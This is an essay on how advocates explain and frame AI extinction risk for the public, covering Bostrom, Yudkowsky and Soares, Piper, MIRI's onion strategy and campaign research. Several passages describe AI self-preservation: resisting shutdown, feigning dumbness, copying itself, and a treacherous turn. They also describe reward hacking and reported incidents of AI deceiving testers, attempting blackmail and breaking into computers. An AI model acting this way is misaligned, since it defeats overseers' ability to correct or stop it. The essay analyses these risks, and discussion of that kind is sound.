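Doubts about whether machines could surpass people used to be the hardest to answer. In 2018 Piper had to admit that nobody knew how to design an AI that could read a book and retain its ideas, so she relied on general reasons. A shortage of computing power had held AI back for most of its history, and that power kept getting cheaper. She also repeated Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who confidently dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An explainer can now point to results. *The case for AI safety* (2026) opens with an OpenAI model that, in May 2026, solved a geometry problem where nobody had improved on Paul Erdős's 1946 result.

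A reader may accept all this and still ask how a program that only produces text could harm anyone. Piper takes up the question in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She points out that companies already build *agents*, AI systems that act independently, and that some have persuaded people to give them a lot of money. She tells readers who expect to outwit a superintelligence that plans to contain one remind her of five-year-olds organising a raid on the biscuits. A child with superglue all over both hands, she writes, is astounded that a parent can work out what happened. The analogy is a good explanation of why the weaker side can't foresee its own mistakes. But it assumes that AI will surpass people by as much as a parent surpasses a small child, which a sceptic may doubt.

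The next doubt, which is more moral than technical, is that a being wise enough to outthink humanity would surely see that killing everyone is wrong, or at least pointless. Goertzel showed some sympathy with this view in a written debate, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), where he said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was in some sense a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and that a machine with different goals could still pursue it intelligently.

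The *orthogonality thesis* is the general form of that answer. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that, with minor exceptions, a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. A final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man so indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays that he would choose agony on one of them over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. In the same way, a machine could plan superbly without grasping moral truths, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey.

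Bostrom notes that the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and that giving a superintelligence any particular goal might be hard in practice. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, objects that in principle a person's head could reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. People will design and teach the machines they build, so those machines won't be random draws from all possible minds. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the thesis to argue that disaster is probable. But if the thesis is true, nobody can count on intelligence alone to make a machine kind.

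Some readers doubt that a machine can have goals at all. The writer Michael Chorost argued in *Slate* that an AI without feelings could not want anything, and so could not fight off people who resisted it. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, replied for the Future of Life Institute with the example of a robot that finds a way round an obstacle because its makers programmed it to reach a destination. It needs no feelings about the destination. (Another of Conn's examples, that Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without wanting anyone to spell properly, is weaker, because Office doesn't look for new ways to get the spelling corrected.)

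*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. Piper explains it with a chess program. The program takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. If it could improve how it judges positions, get more computers or stop someone from switching it off mid-game, those steps would help it win too, and nobody would need to program them in.

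An example with made-up numbers shows why the goal hardly matters. Suppose a machine estimates that it has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody turns it off. Whether the goal is winning at chess or curing malaria, resisting shutdown is worthwhile unless the attempt itself lowers the chance of reaching the goal by more than 80 percentage points. A weak machine does better to cooperate for now if its resistance would be sure to fail and its owners would then rebuild it with another goal.

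To many readers this sounds like giving a computer an animal's fear of death. Bostrom compares self-preservation to filling in tax returns, which nobody would say people have a drive to do. They do it because failing to would get in the way of many other things they want. He adds that software which can copy itself might not try to preserve any one copy, so long as something with the same goals carried on. Goertzel still suspects that people are projecting their own motives onto AI. He compares the thesis to a dog assuming that superintelligent dogs of the future will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields. He also complains that the "wide range" of goals for which Bostrom says it holds could mean 90% of them or 0.01%.

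Karnofsky asked why superintelligence could not be a *tool* that gives advice, like Google Maps, instead of an agent that acts. Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, and it has no reason to trick anyone. In 2012 he could find almost nothing from the institute on this question. Companies have since answered part of it by building agents anyway, because businesses want AI employees. But Yudkowsky and Soares still assume, with hardly any argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this assumption.

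When the argument turns to human values, many people suggest simply telling the machine not to hurt anyone. Explainers reply with examples of instructions that go wrong. Goertzel quotes one from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the instruction rules out interfering with the face muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Real cases are less sinister. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured how far their feet rose off the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. Piper took this case from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind.

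An AI can understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a confidence trickster can. People who use chatbots may overlook this and find the grins unconvincing, since a chatbot plainly understands what "make us smile" means. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host said that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are helpful the vast majority of the time, and asked Soares why this should not give people hope. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. In its familiar form, the analogy is that natural selection favoured people who had more children, but humans went on to invent contraception. In the same way, training can reward good behaviour and still leave a system with goals its trainers never intended.

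The analogy shows that this can happen, but not how often. Piper points out that an AI will answer four every time it is asked for two plus two, so training makes at least some behaviour reliable. The book left her as uncertain as before about whether people could shape an AI's wants. Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile at all, because they have changed over history and already take many forms. But Karnofsky was more pessimistic on this point than the institute he was criticising. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a proof that a machine's goals were friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has been able to test them.

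### Why not switch it off?

Piper made this one of the nine questions in her Vox article. She answered that a smart AI would foresee that people might turn it off if they got nervous, so it would try hard not to make them nervous. It might give reassuring answers about its plans or pretend to be dumber than it was. If it had internet access, it could copy itself to other computers, and turning off one would not stop it. Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the moment when a machine that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to strike.

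Others object that people will stop before they build anything so dangerous. The online essay *Deadly by Default* replies that the builders have strong incentives to believe their work is not dangerous yet, and that if one of them stops, somebody else will usually take the next step.

This part of the argument is hard for readers to accept, because the danger has to stay hidden from people who are looking for it, arrive faster than they can react, or be obvious and go ignored. Goertzel saw no reason to think treacherous turns especially likely, and thought researchers could look for them in systems less intelligent than people. Piper said the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. It is easier to believe that people would ignore an obvious danger. Piper noted that people all over the world already copy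 what AI systems write and run it on their own computers without supervision.

### Bostrom's book and the long article

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the case systematically for the public in one book of about 350 pages. Goertzel thought that all its big ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and that the main difference was presentation. Yudkowsky, he thought, wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to feel like members of an exclusive club, while Bostrom wrote for a "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". Bostrom's approach made the subject hard to dismiss, and Goertzel suspected that the book had helped to alarm Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

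Goertzel did not think Bostrom's book had made the argument any stronger, and he had a new complaint about its careful style. According to Goertzel, Bostrom never states outright that AI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, but his tone suggests it throughout. Goertzel reads the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" as answering, roughly, "maybe". In 2010 he had listed Bostrom among the respected thinkers who did *not* accept the Scary Idea. If a specialist who knew Bostrom personally had to infer his opinion from the tone, other readers would have had trouble too.

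Few people will read such a book, and Piper wrote for those who might read one long article. She organised it around questions a newcomer would ask, and near the top she anticipated the reaction "Wait, what?" She started from problems readers might already know about, such as programs that predict which offenders will reoffend and pick up the justice system's bias against black people. Rosie Campbell, then at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, told her that these were small examples of the larger worry, a gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want. Piper also included sceptics' views and told readers that experts had reached no consensus.

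Other explainers also use a question-and-answer format. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* puts its questions in the voice of someone who thinks nobody should worry. Michael Nielsen (2023) struggled with an ordinary essay and switched to an imaginary interview because he felt that essays on this subject "imply more confidence than warranted". The format lets readers see which answers are weak. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) instead opens with a villain: Larry Page, the billionaire co-founder of Google, who, it reports, has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". This gives the magazine's socialist readers a reason to care before any technical explanation.

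The gap that Goertzel complained about has not closed completely. Piper had been debating Yudkowsky for years by 2025, when she read the book he wrote with Soares. She agreed with about half of it and thought it very important, but she found it exasperating to have to "reconstruct half its argument", and she had to search the online notes for a missing step.

### One warning at three lengths

A short warning might read:

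> AI companies are trying to build machines far more intelligent than people, and those machines could kill everyone.

From this, a listener learns who is responsible and that the danger comes from future machines, which should reassure anyone who thinks the chatbot on their phone is about to attack. But it leaves almost everything else unexplained. The listener, who may well have seen a film with the same plot, will want to know why a machine would do such a thing, how it could, and who says so.

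With a mechanism, the same warning takes 120 words:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that plan and act better than any person. They train these systems on examples and rewards, and nobody can yet check what goal the training has produced. A system can be very capable and still have a bad goal. Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and controls more computers, money and energy. People who might switch it off would therefore be in its way. A system cleverer than its makers could behave well until they could no longer stop it. Even if it hated nobody, people could die because it had taken what they need to live.

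This takes under a minute to say aloud. It explains why a machine without malice might kill people, and partly answers why they couldn't just switch it off. But each sentence gives a sceptic something new to question. A sceptic could say that today's assistants mostly behave well, so perhaps the training works. They could also say that companies could build machines that only give advice, or that nobody has explained how software would take away people's food or air. The claim about behaving well is also hard to test, because a safe machine would behave well too.

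A full chapter would have room for those replies. In outline:

1. What the companies say they want to build, how far they have come, and why experts disagree about the rest.
2. How training works, and what it means for a machine without feelings to have a goal.
3. Why intelligence leaves the goal open, with the objection that a wise machine would be moral.
4. Why most long-term goals reward self-protection, which goals are exceptions, and whether tools could replace agents.
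5. Why human values are hard to specify or train, and what training has already made reliable.
6. How a system might pass its tests and still have the wrong goal, and why competition discourages stopping.
7. One route from a single system to the death of everyone, with some slower routes.
8. What evidence would show the argument to be wrong, how likely the disaster is, and what people could do about it.

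In the chapter, the writer can answer the doubts about helpful assistants and advice-giving tools and admit where the answers are weak, but must defend forecasts and policies that the shorter versions never mentioned. Readers will also argue with the particular route to disaster, even if the writer offers it only as an illustration. Many of them can't judge the technical parts, so they still have to trust the writer, which the full explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

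### The costs of completeness

Nielsen set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about extinction risk, but needed several months of reading and conversation. Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don’t Wear Fedoras* is a primer by a technology writer who knew the field well and still found many of Yudkowsky's arguments difficult. Busy readers can't be expected to understand the arguments more quickly or easily.

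A longer argument also gives people more places to disagree than a one-sentence warning, which doesn't require them to combine the probabilities of separate steps. Someone who thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 33%. That is still frightening, but it is much lower than their confidence in any single step.

The argument also depends heavily on thought experiments, which sound odder as they become more specific. In a scenario from Piper's article, people build an AI to estimate some number with high confidence. It realises that it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers, so it kills everyone with a biological weapon, takes the computers and finishes the calculation. Each step follows from the one before, but the whole story sounds much crazier than "AI could be dangerous". Yudkowsky and Soares describe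 a superintelligence that releases a mild-seeming virus which causes hundreds of rare cancers, though they stress that they are not predicting this in particular. A more abstract version avoids such plots but introduces odd phrases like Bostrom's "functional soup", his term for a population of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that they hardly count as separate individuals.

People who explain AI extinction risk know that it sounds implausible. *So where's this AI thing going*, a guide for lay readers, says it is hard to believe something "this scary and this weird". Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, observes that many people have trouble taking the possibility seriously. Even Goertzel, who agreed with most of the early steps in his own summary of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case, expected the public to regard them as dubious science fiction. Carlini, in *Machines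 of ruthless efficiency*, recommends starting with the dangers people already accept and presenting extinction as a point further along the same spectrum. That makes the beginning of the explanation less strange, but the claim about extinction is as strange as before.

### Incidents in place of thought experiments

In 2018, Piper's best real examples of machines outwitting their makers came from simulations and video games. People explaining the risk now have better examples. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems deceived their testers, attempted blackmail, disobeyed instructions and broke into computers without permission. *Stop AI*, an essay by an AI researcher, uses this kind of evidence to show that the fear is more than a general unease about anything smarter than people, because today's systems sometimes disobey and nobody knows how to prevent it.

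A reader who has heard of an AI deceiving its testers no longer has to imagine how a machine without feelings could do so. Such incidents most directly support the claim that training does not reliably produce the behaviour companies want. They also give some support to the claim that a system may learn harmful methods while pursuing a harmless goal.

These incidents do not prove that AI will cause extinction, which would take far more than a break-in. A system that cheats on one task may have no lasting goal and may behave differently on the next. Somebody noticed each of the publicly known incidents, but any that went unnoticed would not be on the list. A list of failures also does not show how often systems behave well or whether failures are becoming rarer.

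People can also use the same incidents to argue for opposite policies. Piper notes that researchers have learned a great deal from catching AI systems in complicated schemes, which is a reason to hope that more warnings will come in time to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world has already had enough warnings and should stop now, but Piper doesn't think they prove this.

An advocate who cites incidents of misbehaviour as evidence of danger should also accept a fall in misbehaviour as some evidence of safety. Advocates can invoke the treacherous turn and object, with some justification, that a machine hiding its goals would also behave well. But if they treat good behaviour only as evidence of concealment, nothing a machine does could count against their warning. How reassuring good behaviour should be depends on how well researchers can detect such concealment.

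## The case for softening the message

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the public should hear a milder version of the warning, and they have proposed two ways to do this. One is to tell the public mainly about the good AI could do and keep the fullest discussion of the danger for specialists. The other is to talk about danger from the start but choose dangers people already recognise, such as losing a job or a chatbot harming a child.

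### The onion strategy

Around 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote a blog post called *An onion strategy for AGI discussion*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of things a person can. Muehlhauser passed on someone's suggestion for discussing AGI in layers. The outermost layer is for the general public and concentrates on benefits, to avoid setting off "an unproductive panic". The second gives a specialist audience more detail about the risks. The complete discussion of risks and remedies goes into technical publications that only professionals read. MIRI had no official policy on this, but Muehlhauser was leaning towards the idea.

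He also suggested that writers for the public say "astronomical stakes" instead of "existential risk", and "Friendly AI" instead of "AGI risk". Both changes draw attention to what could go right. He suggested replacing "doom by default" with a discussion of the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the complexity of human values. That is odd advice for an outer layer, because it replaces a phrase anyone can understand with reasoning that took Piper a long article to explain.

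Muehlhauser's example of needless alarm was in vitro fertilisation. He says the public had a "freak-out" about it in the 1960s and 1970s, then decided in its favour as soon as the first IVF baby arrived in 1978. Early fear of a technology can be mistaken, but IVF is a strange precedent for MIRI, which thinks the fear of superintelligence is justified. And if a dangerous AI would also behave well, good behaviour cannot reassure people about AI the way a healthy baby could about IVF.

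The engineer K. Eric Drexler's experience is a closer match. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced the public to nanotechnology, building things atom by atom with tiny machines. It included a worst case, which Drexler called "grey goo", in which such machines copy themselves out of control. The media discussed grey goo widely, and the bestselling novel *Prey* used it as a premise. Muehlhauser thought Drexler seemed to wish he had used an onion strategy more successfully.

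Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described his regrets differently. He had included the worst case because he feared people would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. Eighteen years later he still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out, but he regretted the catchy name and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice. He also wished he had described the technology sooner as a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, to replace the image of swarming nanobugs.

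Drexler's case therefore supports using dull names and accurate pictures, but not withholding a risk from the public. It also shows that alarm can do a kind of harm Muehlhauser did not mention. According to Drexler, people in other fields that used the name "nanotechnology" wanted to escape the association with grey goo, and their efforts led to false scientific denials of his original ideas. By 2004, though the public was still talking about grey goo, he considered the scenario an obsolete distraction because nobody had a reason to build a runaway replicator. He worried more about deliberate uses of the technology.

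Muehlhauser suspected that Ray Kurzweil was already using something like an onion strategy. Chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* takes the risks of technology seriously, but most readers seem to finish the book very hopeful. The geneticist George Church put the risks of bioengineering in an epilogue that many readers will skip. If readers do miss these chapters, the soft presentation has kept them calm by leaving them uninformed. Optimism also did not protect Kurzweil from ridicule, since he was the main target when Horgan called the Singularity religious.

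### Objections in the same thread

Most of the critics who replied to Muehlhauser worried about trust. One pointed out that specialists also read what an organisation tells the public, so they would notice if it differed from the technical work and might call the organisation two-faced. Curious members of the public can also find technical papers online, and Muehlhauser had published the strategy itself on an open blog. Another commenter compared the idea to "milk before meat", the practice of teaching newcomers the easy doctrines first, and warned that people recognise a bait and switch. If an organisation knows that some of its ideas look weird, pretending otherwise "just looks fraudulent".

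A third commenter expected the public to detect the spin and thought some alarm would be useful anyway, writing, "I'd like to see a little more panic about AGI." This commenter wanted an outer layer that was simple but still gave a fair picture of the whole subject. Another replied that people usually don't detect spin when professionals do it, and that a simple, fair outer layer is just explaining things to laymen. The point about explanation is right, because an onion strategy differs from ordinary explanation only if the public layer leaves people with a different impression from the inner ones. Coxon, an insider, complained of such a difference in 2026, saying that executives soften in the press what they fear in private.

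Other supporters wanted MIRI to do the opposite. *MIRI strategy*, another forum post, argued that the institute's top priority should be a non-technical pamphlet or video to persuade many people that unfriendly AI was a serious concern. MIRI has since moved a long way in that direction, and Soares now accuses people of cowardice if they soften the warning.

### Safety as responsible innovation

The best evidence for a gentler tone came from the commenter who had spoken for the Oxford and Cambridge centres, using what they called a "responsible innovation" message. They began by saying that the world has many problems, that technology will have to help solve them, and that some of the benefits of AI and synthetic biology will be wonderful. They then said that society can make progress most confidently if scientists and others put some resources into identifying and preventing extreme dangers,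 as a kind of insurance.

According to the commenter, this worked particularly well with British policymakers and people in industry, who took concerns about risk more seriously from someone plainly in favour of progress. "Astronomical stakes" worked less reliably because some listeners, perhaps more of them in Europe, found it grandiose. These are one speaker's impressions, and an official who likes a talk about insurance may still do nothing about the risk.

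The softer message also withholds less than it first appears to. The commenter would tell everyone that extreme dangers are possible, and would discuss a particular danger when asked. Like Price's argument, the message makes a case for precautions that people can accept without agreeing that disaster is likely. Fire doors would be a better comparison than insurance, which understates the problem because it pays out after a fire, and nobody would be left to make a claim after an extinction.

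### Starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for the second approach. They work for the non-profits Seismic Foundation and Centre for Future Generations and the campaigning agency Blue State, and they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves. Their argument begins with *salience*, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others, as distinct from whether they say it worries them. Voters rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment. When an issue has low salience, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens, and the technology lobby is strong. Campaigners therefore need to make more people care about AI, but three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement.

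In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, some 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Around 60% of people in various polls are also concerned about losing control of AI, so these figures alone are not a reason to emphasise the familiar harms. The argument depends on which concern moves people to act. In a message test by the team that ran the survey, existential risk came last of six themes.

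Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction would do badly. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death.

The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some ability doubles every three months. A person who extends the first three months' growth in a straight line expects it to be nine times as great after two years, but it will be 256 times as great. Somebody who makes this mistake will find a scenario in which AI improves itself unrealistic and see no hurry to regulate. The bias is well established, even among educated people who know about it. However, expecting linear progress from AI is a mistake only if AI does improve exponentially, which Lambert disputes. The bias also affects how urgent the danger seems more than whether it seems believable.

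The third reason is the *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember information better when we can relate it to ourselves. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but a takeover by machines is outside everyone's experience. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and a lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it. Google searches about AI and suicide jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The 2023 statement on extinction had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" and hardly any for regulation. This is suggestive, but a finding about memory does not show what people will campaign for, and people may have searched only out of curiosity about the news.

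### How well the research on death has held up

The claim about death comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their culture's values and their own self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about a topic such as dental pain or watching television. After a short unrelated task, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should judge it more harshly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will provoke similar defences and that most people will dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

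That argument relies heavily on research that has not replicated reliably. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a well-known review of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of .35 between the reminder of death and the reaction. But the paper's own five studies, all with American participants, failed to produce the basic effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) had already tried to repeat a classic experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people, and failed both with and without help from the original researchers. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The effect shrank after correction for selective publication and flexible methods, and in several analyses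 it was no longer significant.

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of at least 643 studies by Chen and colleagues, is more favorable to the theory. Some of the studies seem to reflect a real effect, but it varies greatly and many individual results may be spurious. The reviewers advise researchers to expect a correlation of .18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation (the square of the correlation), down from about 12%. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's reading of the same review, suggests the review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

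One large experiment bears on whether people push thoughts of death away. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then complete fragments of words. For example, COFF followed by two blanks could become "coffin" or "coffee". Among the 3,447 students in the analysis, those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an extra 0.17 on average out of a possible six. These words came more easily straight away, although many researchers had expected people to suppress thoughts of death at first, so that the words would come more easily only after a delay.

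People may still dislike talking about death, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite work on people's reluctance to discuss it even with loved ones. But the experiments mostly measured opinions about essays, strangers and social values, and did not test whether people ignore a warning about something that could kill them. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they have no direct evidence of the effect in messages about AI.

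Their own examples also count against the case for softening the message. The story that led people to search Google in August 2025 was about a boy's death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion, and attribute this exception to the audience's knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities. If familiarity made the difference, campaigners might do better to look for incidents that make the extinction risk concrete than to avoid the subject. Coxon's post, ten months after their paper, was a very blunt warning, and an enormous number of people viewed it. The views don't show political support, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the audience cannot engage with the subject.

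### Would support carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to the environmental movement, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. Anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could later apply the same powers to much more dangerous systems.

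They say this is "not automatic". Lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving any regulator new powers or expertise. Companies might also portray the campaign as a moral panic. The paper does not test whether people who join a campaign over jobs or children go on to support measures against extinction.

The hope is most plausible where the same measure would reduce both dangers. An auditor with the right to examine a model before release would help with either, although a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not reveal whether a model was hiding its goals. The hope is less plausible for jobs, because a government can respond to fear of unemployment with retraining or income support and leave the technology just as dangerous. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics,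 and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, a company could satisfy many parents by keeping children off its chatbots while it continued to build superintelligence.

Advocates who lead with familiar harms may also have trouble being heard. A commenter on *An onion strategy for AGI discussion* warned MIRI against talking about robotic cars or military drones, because others with more expertise already did and MIRI would be "lost in the crowd".

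### Leaving out the main worry

Nobody can mention everything, so leaving something out is not always deceptive. Suppose a campaigner who mainly fears extinction asks a mother to sign a petition for safety tests on chatbots that children use. The harm to children is real, the tests would address it, and the mother gets what she signed for, even if she never learns the campaigner's main motive. But if the campaigner then presents her signature as support for a treaty against superintelligence, the mother has good reason to complain.

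The onion's outer layer is harder to defend. Someone who hears mostly about benefits from a speaker who expects disaster will come away believing nearly the opposite of what the speaker believes, about something that could kill them. Hiding either the benefits or the consequences from people changes what they decide. A commenter in the thread paraphrased a book on decision-making by H. W. Lewis, which argues that people decide well when they share in both.

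Wording is a more difficult case. A commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a forum post about political messaging, discusses the phrase "grown not crafted", which advocates use to explain how companies make AI. The phrase is no more truthful than a technical description, but it helps newcomers understand. The commenter places contentious slogans such as "defund the police" in a "messy middle", where content and strategy are hard to separate. "Astronomical stakes" probably belongs there too, because it is accurate if MIRI is right, but a listener could easily take it as a promise.

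Another of Muehlhauser's readers proposed a stricter rule, that anyone who wants to inform people should present the facts in the order that least distorts their judgement, even if another order would persuade more of them. This rule could sometimes justify putting the benefits first, because some groups may turn against an idea unfairly if they hear the frightening parts first.

The rule is awkward for a campaign built on cases like Adam Raine's. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that Raine's death may make people think such cases are more common than they are, but still recommend vivid stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner could tell Raine's story honestly by adding that such deaths seem rare.

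They also want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs much broader regulation. A speaker could go further and say that companies which can't reliably make a chatbot safe for a teenager are trying to build something far more powerful that might kill everyone. The speaker would then be open about the risk, but would bring back the claim the strategy was meant to avoid.

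## The case for stating the danger bluntly

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks advocates should state the danger from the start. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a MIRI blog post from summer 2025, he urged people who fear an AI catastrophe to say what they believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy.

Soares thinks embarrassment is contagious. People are good at reading a speaker's mood, so if an advocate sounds ashamed of worrying about extinction, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to take it seriously if the advocate treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Lawson (2025), the editor of a journal for family doctors, described this embarrassment in his review of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that repeating its message "almost brings a blush" because it seems so melodramatic. Soares thinks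 advocates can speak with authority instead, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the worry, and he suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that those people don't. Horgan's reply about accomplished Catholics counters that suggestion, but not the point about embarrassment.

Soares also argues that a mild proposal makes an extreme warning harder to believe. A person who expects everyone to die but asks only for annual safety reports seems either not to mean it or to want something else. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. If he is right, an onion strategy can make people trust an organisation less even when nobody discovers the inner layers.

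Finally, Soares thinks officials are often more worried than advocates assume. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest said only that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that AI might improve itself until it wiped everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

### Seven security professionals

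Soares can't share all the details of such dinners, so readers can't check them. Some people have told him that politicians are probably saying what they think their supporters want to hear. Officials who accept Soares's dinner invitations may also be unusually interested in the subject.

Soares therefore relies more on the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one claimed to have no time, which Soares admits may have been a polite refusal. Most of the people they reached through slight personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also endorsed it. Few of the famous strangers they emailed wrote back, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of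 Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

Even if the seven had been a random sample of security professionals, five of them praising the book would be compatible with anything from about 29% to 96% of the profession doing so. They were not a random sample, because Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask. A bigger problem is that nobody sent a similar group a milder book. The praise shows that some serious people will publicly endorse very blunt language, which many advocates had doubted, but it doesn't show that they would have liked a cautious book less. Politicians can also agree with a blunt message and still not want to be associated with it, like the members of Congress who stayed silent in public.

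### One failed bill, two lessons

Friends of Soares helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand enforceable regulation. They wrote something milder, the legislature weakened it further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a more watered-down version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J. D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thought these politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction and instead saw it as an attempt to rig the rules of a normal young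 industry.

The veto can't settle this disagreement, because both theories predicted it. Suppose a bill fails 80% of the time whether its message is too strong or too weak. Its failure then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Soares concedes that the evidence didn't distinguish between his view and his friend's.

The details also don't show which theory is right. The bill passed the legislature, so its message was acceptable to a majority there, and its fate then depended on Newsom. He said he objected because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which doesn't fit either theory well. Cruz and Vance had no vote in California, and an opponent of regulation can talk about China whether or not he has heard about extinction. Soares also describes the bill as more or less requiring annual reports, which makes it sound milder than it was, since developers would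 also have needed to be able to shut their models down. Similar bills in several states, presented by advocates in different ways, would be much better evidence.

The drafter later shifted a little, saying that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can support without seeming extreme, but that success in 2025 didn't mean the same bluntness would have worked in 2023. Soares and his friends also disagreed about a January 2025 interview in which Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. The friends noticed that Cruz was rather dismissive, while Soares was glad that Cruz was starting to think about the right danger. Cruz has since called the risk "scary as hell", which supports Soares's reading, but he said so twenty months after the interview and after the Hugging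 Face break-in.

### Bold content, polite tone

In the forum version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains that by courage he means naming the real problem plainly, which an advocate can do without being rude. He would be happy with someone who stated their belief to a senator, said the senator didn't have to agree, offered to discuss the reasons, and suggested working together in the meantime where their interests overlapped.

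Soares objects to people who say something milder than they believe. He thinks an advocate who believes superintelligence is the listener's most likely cause of death should say so, and he calls it cowardly for that advocate to say only that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons. He also dislikes it when people who think the chance of extinction is substantial argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention. A commenter advised against this argument because people regularly hear such pleas and have learned to ignore them, which is how most of the public deals with Pascal's mugging.

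Being blunt in this sense means saying accurately what you believe, which doesn't always require the most alarming words. Another commenter rejects the title of Soares's book but would say without embarrassment that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Someone else noticed that Soares's good examples mostly describe what the speaker thinks, while his bad ones press the listener to agree.

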